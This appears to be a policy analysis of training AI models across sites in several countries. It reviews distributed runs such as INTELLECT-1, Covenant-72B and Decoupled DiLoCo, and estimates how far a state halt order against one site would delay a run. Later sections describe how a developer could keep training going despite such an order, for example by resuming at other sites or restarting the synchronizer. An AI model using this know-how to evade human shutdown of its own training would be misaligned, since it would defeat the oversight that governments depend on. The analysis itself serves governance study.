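Most of these results concern models that use every parameter for every token. Training a mixture-of-experts model also requires spreading tokens evenly among the experts, and each site can check the balance only on its own data. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports comparable benchmark scores for models with 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has about ten times as many active parameters, and published tests do not show whether local balancing works as well at that size.

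Sites in different countries may also have different chips. The Google team trained a 2-billion-parameter model with eight replicas on two generations of its chips. The slowest replicas were 18% behind the fastest, and the team then added another 10% of variation. When every merge waited for all replicas, goodput (the share of available cluster time spent on useful training steps) was 84%. Merging as soon as any replica was ready raised goodput to 100%, but the average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 and the image score from 37.6 to 25.7. A short grace period for slower replicas kept goodput at 100% and brought the scores back to 55.3 and 37.0, so differences of this size seem manageable. The team did not test a run in which one country has several times as many chips as the others, and Charles and colleagues always gave each replica an equal share of the batch.

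The largest disagreement is about what happens after pretraining. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) used DiLoCo to train a chatbot with about 550 million parameters on eight replicas that synchronized every 100 steps. After further training on conversations, its combined chat score was 0.016, compared with 0.119 for the version trained the ordinary way. Switching to ordinary training after pretraining did not help. They conclude that DiLoCo had damaged the model's internal representations in a way that later training could not repair.

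A badly tuned pretraining run is at least as likely an explanation. Acker and colleagues report a pretraining loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher than with ordinary training, while Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 with the same model size and number of replicas, though they synchronized more often. The Google team got a different result with a 5-billion-parameter model pretrained on a trillion tokens. After both models went through the same light version of the team's usual later training, the DiLoCo model scored higher than the ordinary one on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8), lower on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4), and nearly the same on coding.

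Neither experiment shows how a model pretrained at separate sites responds to the long reinforcement learning stage that developers now use to improve reasoning. Pretraining could leave small weaknesses that make this stage less effective, and the estimates above would miss this effect because they are all based on loss.

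## Runs that have crossed borders, and their distance from the frontier

Most of the efficiency estimates above come from experiments inside data centers with fast networks. Since 2024, a few companies and one international consortium have trained models over real long-distance links. They had to cope with unreliable connections, unequal machines and participants who left, and none of their models came near the size of a leading model.

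### INTELLECT-1: five countries in 2024

Prime Intellect pretrained INTELLECT-1 between October 10 and November 22, 2024. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), 30 companies and individuals lent machines in five countries across North America, Europe and Asia. Each machine, or node, was a server with eight H100 chips that held its own replica of the model. The run started with four nodes and peaked at 14, or 112 chips.

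The nodes used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then exchanged updates rounded to 8 bits. The time for the exchange depended on where the nodes were:

| Location of the nodes | Median time to synchronize | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States only | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

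An update of 10 billion 8-bit numbers is 10 gigabytes, and in a ring of 14 nodes each node sends nearly twice that. The median times therefore correspond to about 1.4 Gbps per node within the United States and 0.3 Gbps worldwide. Very little of the delay comes from distance itself, since a leased 100 Gbps channel could carry the same exchange in about 1.5 seconds.

Fast links could also turn slow for no apparent reason, and some worldwide exchanges took twice the median time. The software kept measuring the bandwidth between nodes and arranged the ring so that its slowest link was as fast as possible. The private network joining the machines was a bottleneck too, especially between continents.

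Nodes joined and left throughout the run. Each sent a signal every 2 seconds, and the software removed any node that sent none for 6 seconds. A new node had to copy the model from another node, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The team paused the whole run during this time, because nodes that joined without a pause caused small jumps in the loss. Gradual changes in membership did little harm, but when four of 12 nodes dropped out simultaneously, the team went back to a checkpoint.

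The finished model, INTELLECT-1, was roughly as good as Meta's LLaMA-7B, a smaller model from early 2023 trained on the same amount of text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gives 25%, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5%, LLaMA-7B 35.1% and LLaMA-13B 46.9%. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3% and LLaMA-7B 78.2%. The models learned from different text, so these scores can't show how much of the shortfall came from DiLoCo. Later fine-tuning raised INTELLECT-1's MMLU score to 49.9%, but that stage used outputs from Llama 3.1 405B, a much stronger model.

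### Nous Research's 15B run and Consilience

Nous Research tested DisTrO in 2024 by pretraining a 15-billion-parameter model. According to the company's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, the chips came from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster. These are data center computing providers, so the run tested cooperation between professional operators, not between home computer owners. VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model* describes the hardware as heterogeneous, meaning that equipment differed between sites.

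The company then built Psyche, a network for training models on machines that different parties own. A program on the Solana blockchain tracks the state of a run, while the machines send their updates directly to one another. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* adds a further compression step to DisTrO. Each machine sends only the sign of each selected number, positive or negative, which made the messages less than a third as large.

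Psyche's first large model was Consilience, with 40 billion parameters. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research called its training the largest distributed pretraining run yet, by parameters and by amount of training text. The company also announced that it was "moving from provability to performance" and would train several new models in parallel. The Consilience checkpoint that PsycheFoundation posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face dates from August 2025, and most of the newer models listed beside it have 4 billion parameters.

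By then Consilience had processed about 1.2 trillion tokens, which works out at 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times the compute of INTELLECT-1. Yet it scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests in a later comparison, and its MMLU score of 24.2% was no better than guessing. These scores are low for the amount of compute, but DisTrO may not be the cause. The two models were trained on different text. Developers also usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, which improves scores considerably, so a run that stops before that phase scores lower than it would have at the end.

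A later run on Psyche gives better evidence about speed. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the company fine-tuned the same model twice, once with ordinary methods and once with DisTrO on 24 Psyche nodes. The Psyche run processed 144,000 tokens per second, about the same as ordinary training, because the nodes kept computing while their messages were in transit. But fine-tuning starts from a finished model and takes far less computation than pretraining.

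### INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning over slow links

Prime Intellect did no pretraining for its next model. It started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and improved it with two weeks of reinforcement learning (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*).

Anyone with suitable chips could join the run as a worker, using a copy of the model to generate attempted solutions to mathematics and programming problems. A central cluster controlled by Prime Intellect used these attempts to update the weights, then sent the new version back to the workers. Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes in the run.

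The central cluster needed about 22 minutes for each round of training. Sending out the 62 gigabytes of new weights took 14 minutes on average, at about 0.6 Gbps. Another 22 to 29 minutes passed before enough attempts had come back and passed inspection. If the cluster had waited for attempts from the latest version, it would have been idle for 36 to 43 minutes in every cycle. Instead, it trained on attempts from a version two rounds old. Two rounds take 42 to 44 minutes, which is about long enough to cover the delay.

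Attempts from a slightly older model do little damage because its correct solutions to mathematics problems are still correct. In smaller tests, Jaghouar and colleagues found that a lag of up to four rounds gave the same results as no lag. Pretraining tolerates delay less well because a late gradient was computed for parameters that have since changed.

Reinforcement learning also puts most of the work on machines that need no fast link. The workers, which never had to communicate with each other, did about 4.5 times as much computation as the central cluster. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the workers' share to grow as the tasks become harder and fewer attempts succeed.

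The run improved the model only slightly. The model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on the 2024 edition and from 64.8% to 64.9% on the 2025 edition. Its ability to follow instructions fell a little. QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement, so the run is better evidence that the logistics work than that they produce a stronger model.

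In such a run, the location of the central cluster matters most to a state considering a halt order. Shutting down that cluster stops the learning everywhere, at least until the developer sets up another, but shutting down the workers in one country only slows the supply of attempts. Every worker receives a full copy of the weights, though without the optimizer state that a checkpoint includes.

### Covenant-72B: the largest run over the internet

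Covenant AI began training the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B in September 2025. *Checkpoint One* (templarresearch) announced a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run ended at about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

Anyone could take part without permission, but each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, NVIDIA chips a generation newer than the H100. The run used the Bittensor blockchain network, which rewards contributors. Because strangers supplied the updates, the system had to detect useless or copied work. A validator program applied a participant's update to the model and measured whether the loss fell on a small sample of text. It also compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with that on other text. Participants whose updates helped more with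 the other text received a negative score, because they had probably not trained on their assigned share.

The validator selected at most 20 updates per round. On average, 24.4 participants were active and 16.9 had their updates selected, and at least 70 contributed at some point. Participation was lower than the developers had planned for, so they extended the training schedule by 13,500 steps.

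Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing (30 steps of SparseLoCo) and about 70 seconds of synchronizing, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. Lidin and colleagues give the connection speeds as at most 110 megabits per second for sending and 500 for receiving, but these speeds don't fit the other figures. Compression by a factor of 146 leaves an update of about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to send at 110 megabits per second. Receiving the other 19 updates at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. If the speeds were in megabytes per second, the exchange would take close to the reported 70 seconds. The participants probably had connections of about 0.9 Gbps for sending and 4 Gbps for receiving, which are common for servers in data centers but fast for a home.

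Lidin and colleagues tested their model against others under the same conditions. The compute figures in this table follow from model size and training text:

| Model | Where trained | Compute (FLOP) | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 0.6 × 10²³ | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
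| LLaMA-2-7B | One cluster | 0.8 × 10²³ | 45.1 | 76.2 | 41.7 |
| K2 (65B) | One cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

(ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower than in its own report because these tests gave the models no worked examples.)

Covenant-72B matched LLaMA-2-70B on two of the three tests with a little over half the compute. Better training text probably explains part of this, because the public collections have improved a great deal since LLaMA-2 came out in 2023. K2 is closer in size and compute, and each of the two models scored higher on some tests. After fine-tuning for conversation, K2 was clearly better at school mathematics problems (79.0% against 63.9%), and Covenant-72B was better at following instructions. The results make a severe penalty from spreading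 the run unlikely, but they can't rule out a compute penalty of 20% or 30%.

Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run, but it depended on shared services. All updates passed through storage rented from the American company Cloudflare, and participants could use only the updates the validator had selected. Covenant-72B is the largest known training run over the internet, but the number of borders it crossed is uncertain because Lidin and colleagues counted participants by their blockchain identifiers, which do not reveal a country.

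### Project Tapestry: three countries without a common owner

The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organizations, wants institutions in different countries to train a shared model that all of them can use and adapt. In June 2026 it announced that BharatGen, an Indian AI company, would anchor this effort. Its *Project Tapestry* presents the first results, called Milestone Zero and dated September 1, 2026.

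BharatGen in India, Monash University in Australia, and sites in Sydney and Virginia trained and tuned shared models in two trials. They exchanged only weights, so each site's training text stayed where it was. The trials were proofs of concept, and the consortium plans to build its first small model from scratch by the end of 2026.

The clearest technical finding is that, with total training held constant, halving the number of times the sites merged their models made the result about a third worse. That is a much larger effect than the DiLoCo experiments would suggest. In tests by Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, merging every 500 steps instead of every 100 raised perplexity by 22%. Tapestry's sites may have merged so rarely to begin with that each merge mattered a great deal. They also trained on different local text, so fewer merges gave each site fewer chances to learn what the others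 had learned.

Unequal equipment caused another failure. The Indian site had more chips and a better network connection than the Australian one, so it finished its data first, merged only a couple of updates from its partner, and learned mostly alone. A company that controls the schedule at every site can avoid this by giving a slower site fewer inner steps or a smaller share of the text. Institutions that each decide how many chips to contribute will find it harder.

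Disconnections caused less trouble. When one site dropped out, the others continued from the latest update they had received, and no site waited for another beyond a set limit. This is encouraging for a developer who fears losing a site, although the sites in these results had only lost contact and had not closed for good.

The project also tried to adapt models to local cultures by training them further on culturally specific text. This changed the models' answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change their behavior in open-ended conversation. The result weakens one of the reasons countries might have for joining such a run.

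According to the AI Alliance, Tapestry differs from one company training in several data centers because its participants have "no employer, no jurisdiction and no hardware" in common. No single authority controls the run, although the design calls for centralized technical integration. A halt order addressed to BharatGen would not bind Monash University, and each institution would still have the shared model. The stakes are low for now because the consortium plans no attempt at frontier scale before summer 2027, and will make one only if it finds enough compute, data and money.

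### Core Automation: two clusters 9,000 miles apart

In November 2026, Core Automation's *Hitchhiker's guide to training on compute islands* described a run much closer to what a single determined developer might do. It reported training a mixture-of-experts model with roughly 32 billion parameters on two clusters about 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometers) apart, joined by a 25 Gbps link. No country's mainland is that wide, so the clusters were almost certainly in different countries.

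Light in optical fiber takes at least 72 milliseconds to cover the distance, which adds almost nothing to an exchange that takes seconds. At 16 bits per number, 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes, which a 25 Gbps link carries in about 20 seconds. At 4 bits, the transfer takes about 5 seconds. Exchanging full 16-bit gradients at every step would leave the chips idle most of the time unless each step were very long, but an exchange every 30 or 100 steps would add little idle time.

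The same link would be fast enough for a much larger model. If two sites divided the Llama-sized run from the earlier example, each would send 200 gigabytes at 4-bit precision every 100 steps. Over 25 Gbps this takes 64 seconds, or 8% of the 800 seconds of computing, and Streaming DiLoCo could send most of the data while computing continues.

The run was also organized differently from INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. One developer directed both clusters over a link of known capacity, so the run didn't need defenses against unknown participants or rewards to attract them. The training was distributed rather than decentralized, and a state could identify its coordinator. Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo had a similar structure, but it trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States and did not cross a border.

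### The runs side by side

| Run | Parties and places | Model and training text | Links | Time spent computing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 30 contributors, five countries | 10B, 1 trillion tokens | 0.5 to 4 Gbps | 83% worldwide | Near LLaMA-7B |
| Nous 15B (2024) | Five compute providers | 15B | Internet | — | Test of DisTrO |
| Consilience (2025) | Approved participants | 40B, 1.2 trillion tokens | Internet | — | Below INTELLECT-1 |
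| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | Central cluster and over 800 nodes | 32B, reinforcement learning only | About 0.6 Gbps | Central cluster almost always busy | Slightly above QwQ-32B |
| Covenant-72B (2025–26) | At least 70 participants, countries unknown | 72B, 1.1 trillion tokens | Probably 0.9 Gbps out, 4 Gbps in | 94.5% | Near LLaMA-2-70B |
| Project Tapestry (2026) | India, Australia, United States | Shared trial models | — | — | A third worse with half the merges |
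| Core Automation (2026) | One developer, two clusters 14,500 km apart | About 32B, mixture of experts | 25 Gbps | — | — |

The pretraining runs got larger and wasted less time between 2024 and 2026. Covenant-72B has seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, yet its pauses were less than a sixth as long, because of better compression and probably faster connections. The number of chips grew much less, from 112 older chips for INTELLECT-1 to 160 B200s for Covenant-72B (twenty participants with eight each).

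### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated a thousandfold gap between training runs conducted over the internet and the frontier. It also found that the compute used in internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute had grown about fivefold a year.

Covenant-72B was still in training at that time. Its final size leaves the gap much as it was, or wider if the informal guess of 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos is about right:

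| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Below Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) | Below a run of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times | 17,000 times |
| Consilience | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times | 3,500 times |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,100 times | 2,100 times |

INTELLECT-1 is the largest of these whose participating countries are documented. For pretraining that certainly crossed borders, the demonstrated gap is therefore closer to 10,000 than to 1,000. (Core Automation's run could change this, depending on how much text the model processed.)

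The time needed to catch up depends heavily on the growth rates. If decentralized runs grow by a factor of g each year and frontier runs by a factor of f,

years to catch up = log(gap) / log(g / f)

If decentralized runs grow 20-fold a year and frontier runs grow fivefold, decentralized runs would close the 2,100-fold gap in about five and a half years, which is also Epoch AI's estimate. If decentralized runs grew only tenfold a year, they would take 11 years, and at fivefold they would never catch up.

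Recent growth in compute has been closer to fivefold a year than 20-fold. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and was reported about 16 months after the INTELLECT-1 run ended. Had the 20-fold trend continued from INTELLECT-1, a run of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times the compute of Covenant-72B, would have been finished by March 2026. Two runs are a weak basis for a trend, and one large project could restore the old rate. But the 600,000-fold increase began from a tiny base in 2020, and growth of that kind usually slows once a project needs hundreds of expensive chips.

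Another Epoch AI figure understates the gap. It puts the effective speed of the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. At that speed, the whole run would have taken six days, but it lasted for months. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 7 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second, which would make a frontier data center about 4,000 times faster. Epoch AI's figure probably reflects the chips' theoretical speed or includes chips that were not contributing.

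Bandwidth no longer explains most of this gap. Epoch AI thinks existing methods, combined, could probably support much larger runs over the internet, and that the harder part is assembling the chips. It looked at two precedents for pooling hardware. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is 40 times the compute of Covenant-72B but still far below the frontier. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its participants directly and automatically, while a training project would have to find someone to pay for the model.

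Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 in the coming years but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Evidence since December 2025 supports that conclusion and may strengthen it.

The thousandfold gap between these runs and the frontier is much less reassuring when the developer already owns the chips, because it reflects how much computing power volunteers and small companies have pooled rather than the limits of the methods. A frontier developer with large data centers in several countries would start with the chips, staff and money that Covenant AI had to gather. It would still lack evidence of how well models learn with these methods at frontier scale, because nobody has published a low-communication pretraining run of 10²⁵ FLOP or more. The developer would have to trust results from runs dozens to hundreds of times smaller or pay for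 links fast enough for ordinary training.

### What frontier developers do

Frontier developers already divide training runs among data centers. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centers, according to its 2023 technical report. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had pretrained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centers. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that its new Fairwater site in Atlanta would work with another in Wisconsin as a single system. According to Epoch AI, it is common for the largest companies to build linked gigawatt-scale sites.

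None of these three cases is known to have crossed a border. Both of Microsoft's sites are in the United States, and Google and OpenAI did not name theirs. A company that splits a run because it lacks local power can usually find more sites in the same large country, so it would need another reason to go abroad, such as cheap electricity, foreign investment or fear of a halt order.

Reinforcement learning could cross borders sooner than pretraining. A company that rents chips in several countries could run the workers wherever chips are idle and keep the central cluster at home, as Prime Intellect did on a small scale. This would save money, which would give developers a reason to do it even if they had never considered halt orders.

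### Where the chips are

To spread a run over several countries, a developer needs enough chips in each of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's large AI clusters, China about 15%, and all other countries together about 10%. These figures are approximate because the data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity and is now well over a year old. The shares are counted by location, and American companies own many of the clusters outside the United States.

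Epoch AI estimated that the total stock of AI chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon was equivalent to 15.7 million H100s in December 2025. If the same shares applied to that stock, countries other than the United States and China would have had about 1.6 million. The Llama-sized example needs 4,000 H100s at each of three sites. That is 0.25% of the 1.6 million per site, so many countries could host a site.

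A run the size of Grok 4's is harder to split across countries. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, completing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 93 days takes about 155,000 H100s. If a developer divided them equally among the United States and two smaller countries, each site would need about 52,000, and the two sites abroad would together use about 6% of all the chips outside the United States and China. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, they would use about 13%. Other customers already use most of those chips, and few countries have enough to spare for one site.

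A frontier run is therefore more likely to be split unevenly, with most of the chips in the United States and smaller sites elsewhere. Each foreign site could hold a full copy of the model, but an order closing the American site would remove most of the computing power. If 80% of the chips were there, the remaining sites would need five times as long to finish the remaining steps, even if losing the American site did not otherwise damage the training.

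## What happens when one country's site is switched off

A halt order against one site removes that site's chips from the training run. Whether it also disrupts the other sites depends on what their software does when the halted site's updates stop arriving.

### Training that waits for every site

In ordinary training, closing one site stops training at all of them. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on finding faults in large training runs, explains that each exchange waits for every required participant, so one missing participant blocks the whole step. The operators then have to find the fault, remove the missing machines from the run and restart from the last good checkpoint.

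*FailBench* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) tested the effect of a sudden shutdown by killing one of eight chips during training. Six of the eight setups stopped completely, including ring all-reduce and every setup that split the model between chips. The surviving chips took about ten minutes to detect the failure because PyTorch, the training software, allows 600 seconds for a reply by default. With a 30-second limit, they detected it after 30 seconds.

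The two setups that continued did not need a response from every worker. One used gossip. In the other, a central server averaged whatever gradients arrived within 5 seconds. Losing one of its seven workers reduced throughput by 13.7%, close to that worker's one-seventh share. The tests used small models on two neighboring machines, so the timings would differ between countries, but the reason a setup halts or continues would be the same.

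Even if the whole training run stops, a developer with several data centers can restart it quickly. If each site holds a full replica of the model, the remaining sites can form a smaller group and resume training, probably within minutes or hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run had more than 400 interruptions in 54 days, so large developers are used to restarting.

Plain DiLoCo also waits for every site, but only at the outer step. The closest real case to a country dropping out is when INTELLECT-1 suddenly lost four of its 12 nodes and the team had to go back to a checkpoint.

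### How Decoupled DiLoCo carries on

In April 2026, Google DeepMind and Google Research published Decoupled DiLoCo, a version in which no site waits for another. Google calls each replica and its chips a learner. A central program, the synchronizer, merges the learners' progress. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes the process as follows:

1. Each learner trains continuously on its own share of the text. After every inner step, it tells the synchronizer how many steps it has taken, and how many tokens it has processed, since it last received each part of the model.
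2. The model has 24 fragments, and one is due for merging at each step. The synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. Google usually set the quorum to one.
3. If there is time to spare, the synchronizer waits a little longer so that slower learners can take part. This is the grace window.
4. The synchronizer collects the fragment from every learner that has reported, gives each version a weight, and takes an outer step with Nesterov momentum, as in DiLoCo.
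5. It sends the new fragment to all connected learners, which replace their own version with it and continue training.

A learner that has gone offline gets a weight of zero. With a quorum of one, training could continue even if only one learner were left.

The grace window uses time that the chips would spend computing anyway. Google allows two inner steps for each merge, so

spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

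If each step takes 8 seconds, a quorum is reached after 1 second and synchronization takes 9 seconds, 6 seconds are left. The synchronizer can wait for part of that time without delaying the learners. This window matters for quality because merging as soon as any one learner was ready lowered scores in Google's tests with unequal chips.

The weights prevent a learner that has done little work from counting as much as the others:

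weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

Suppose learner A has processed 100 million tokens in 20 steps and learner B, which has lost half its chips, has processed 50 million in 20 steps. Each learner's weight is its tokens multiplied by its tokens per step, both in millions, so A's weight is 100 × 5 = 500 and B's is 50 × 2.5 = 125. B therefore has a fifth of the total weight, although it processed a third of the text. The formula gives more weight to progress made in large batches because their gradients are less noisy.

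Losing a learner also makes the outer step larger, because averaging shortens the outer gradient less when fewer learners take part. If a run went from four learners to one, the average would be twice as long, and the old outer learning rate might be too high. Google's team avoids this by averaging lengths and directions separately, so the step stays about the same length however many learners remain. For two outer gradients of length 1 at right angles, the plain average has a length of 0.71, while this method gives 1. The team used it for everything except the model's token embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers.

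A learner that returns after a short break continues from its slightly outdated parameters and receives new fragments in the normal cycle. After a long absence, it copies the parameters and optimizer state from a healthy learner. The other learners keep training during the transfer, and the returning learner stores the fragments that arrive and applies them afterwards. A new learner joins in the same way.

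The transfer to a new site must finish within one synchronization cycle. For the Llama-sized run, the copy would be about 4.8 terabytes and would take about six and a half minutes to send over a 100 Gbps channel. A cycle of 100 steps lasts more than 13 minutes, so a new site could join without interrupting the run.

### The evidence from simulated failures

Google designed the system to withstand hardware failures and tested it mainly against simulated ones. The team assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, one would fail every 26 seconds. Each failure temporarily removed the chip's slice, a small group of connected chips, from the run. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, and the team reduced the batch size to match what the simulated cluster would have lost.

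The simulation gave these figures for goodput (useful cluster time):

| Setup | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, full stop at each failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic ordinary training | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 learners | 96% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

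Elastic training drops the failed slice and continues with the rest, but the whole cluster has to pause while it reorganizes. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement (Douillard, 2026), compares the method's 88% with 27% for conventional training without elasticity. Elastic training, which a large developer would probably use, reaches 58%.

The advantage is smaller with fewer learners, because each failure then interrupts more of the run. A developer with three or four sites could still place several learners at each.

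To see whether the failures harmed the model, Google trained one with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using eight learners. The average benchmark scores were:

| Training method | Simulated failures | Text | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic ordinary training | None | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Elastic ordinary training | 1.2 million chips | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | None | 69.8 | 58.8 |
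| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.2 million chips | 69.8 | 58.6 |

Differences this small are probably noise. A mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters also did about as well with failures as without them.

In a separate experiment over real distances, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four parts of the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 Gbps. Training ran about as fast as it did with all learners in one data center, and Douillard says it was more than 20 times as fast as conventional methods. Google's team concedes that this last comparison is somewhat contrived, since anyone planning conventional training over such distances would reserve more bandwidth. The published results of this run cover speed but not the loss of a region.

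Unlike these failures, a halt order removes a whole site at once, and the site may never come back. Google's tests included the loss of entire learners, but those learners later returned. No published test permanently removes one country's share of a large run.

Two smaller experiments from the original DiLoCo tests of 2023 come closer to a site shutdown. In one, halving the number of replicas midway did no harm beyond the lost computation. In the other, the number fell gradually from eight to one, and the final quality matched that of a run in which it rose from one to eight.

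Google's team also trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four permanent learners and up to 12 temporary ones that joined and left, to simulate borrowing idle chips at night. The run repeatedly shrank from 16 learners to four, but its average scores stayed within 0.1 points of those from a run with four learners throughout. The system can evidently lose three quarters of its learners without harming the model, at least when the departures are planned and the model is small.

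Runs that pool volunteers' machines have had far more real departures. Avraham and colleagues recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures over 40 days in the run that produced Pluralis's 8.6-billion-parameter model. In separate tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, learning suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in averaging, and it recovered once the software removed the failing ones. But volunteers usually leave at different times, whereas a state could disconnect every volunteer machine on its territory at once. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues still list full fault tolerance as an unsolved problem in decentralized training, especially when delays are correlated.

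### How long an order delays the run

If the remaining sites continue at full speed, the delay is easy to calculate. Let the planned length of the run be 1, and suppose an order stops a share s of the compute after a fraction f of the work is done. The remaining work is 1 − f, and the surviving sites do it at a speed of 1 − s. The total time is therefore

total time = f + (1 − f) / (1 − s)

If an order closes one site halfway through the planned 93-day, three-country run and leaves two thirds of the chips running, training takes 0.5 + 0.5 / (2/3) = 1.25 times as long as planned, or about 116 days. If the closed site held three quarters of the chips, training would take 0.5 + 0.5 / 0.25 = 2.5 times as long as planned, or about 232 days.

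| Share of compute stopped | At the start | Halfway | After 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 116 days | 105 days | 95 days |
| One third | 140 days | 116 days | 98 days |
| One half | 186 days | 140 days | 102 days |
| Three quarters | 372 days | 232 days | 121 days |
| Nine tenths | 930 days | 512 days | 177 days |

The delay rises steeply as the halted site's share of the chips approaches 100%. A state that hosts a fifth of the chips can delay the run by at most 23 days, while one that hosts nine tenths can make the run impractical. Because so many of the world's AI chips are in the United States, an American order could easily fall near the bottom of the table. An order that arrives after 90% of the work is done adds only a tenth of the delay it would have caused at the start.

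If a second country later shuts down its site, the run slows further. Suppose one of three equal sites closes halfway through the work and another closes when three quarters of the work is done. The run then takes 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.625 times as long as planned, or about 151 days.

Google's experiment with temporary learners supports the formula. In the largest version, the run did half its computation with 16 learners and half with four, and took 0.62 times as long as a run with four throughout. A run with 16 throughout would ideally have taken 0.25 times as long. The mixed run therefore took about 2.5 times as long as the ideal 16-learner run, which matches the formula's result for losing three quarters of the compute at the halfway point.

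The formula assumes that the finished model depends on the total amount of computation, not on when it was done, as the tests from 2023 suggest. It leaves out the pause while the sites reorganize, which adds to the total time. The developer would also have to stretch the planned decline in the learning rate over the longer run. But two replicas lose less to averaging than three, so the real delay might be slightly shorter. The developer could shorten it further by adding chips at the remaining sites.

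It could also keep to the original date and accept a weaker model. By then the run would have used

compute used = f + (1 − f) × (1 − s)

of the planned amount. This is 83% if a third of the chips stop at the halfway point, and 62.5% if three quarters do. The scaling law for ordinary training puts the resulting loss about 0.9% and 2.3% higher. These figures are rough, because that law assumes a developer who chooses the model's size to suit the compute, and here the size is already fixed. An order against a minority of the chips might therefore have little effect on the model the developer releases.

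### What can make one site decisive

All these figures assume the closed site contributed only computing power. It may also have had a role that no other site can take over immediately.

The most obvious target for a halt order is the synchronizer, which in Decoupled DiLoCo holds the shared parameters and the outer optimizer's momentum. If it shut down, the learners would keep training, since they never wait for it, but nothing would merge their work. Their copies of the model would diverge, and after several hundred steps, roughly an hour or more in the Llama-sized run, merging them would probably make the model noticeably worse. The developer could avoid this by returning every site to the last merged version.

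A replacement synchronizer needs no AI chips, and Google runs its synchronizer on ordinary processors. For a model with 400 billion parameters at 32 bits, the synchronizer would have to hold about 3.2 terabytes, which a few large servers can do. If a recent copy of its data existed elsewhere, closing the synchronizer's site would stop the run only until the developer started another synchronizer. In versions of DiLoCo where every site computes the outer step, there is no synchronizer to close.

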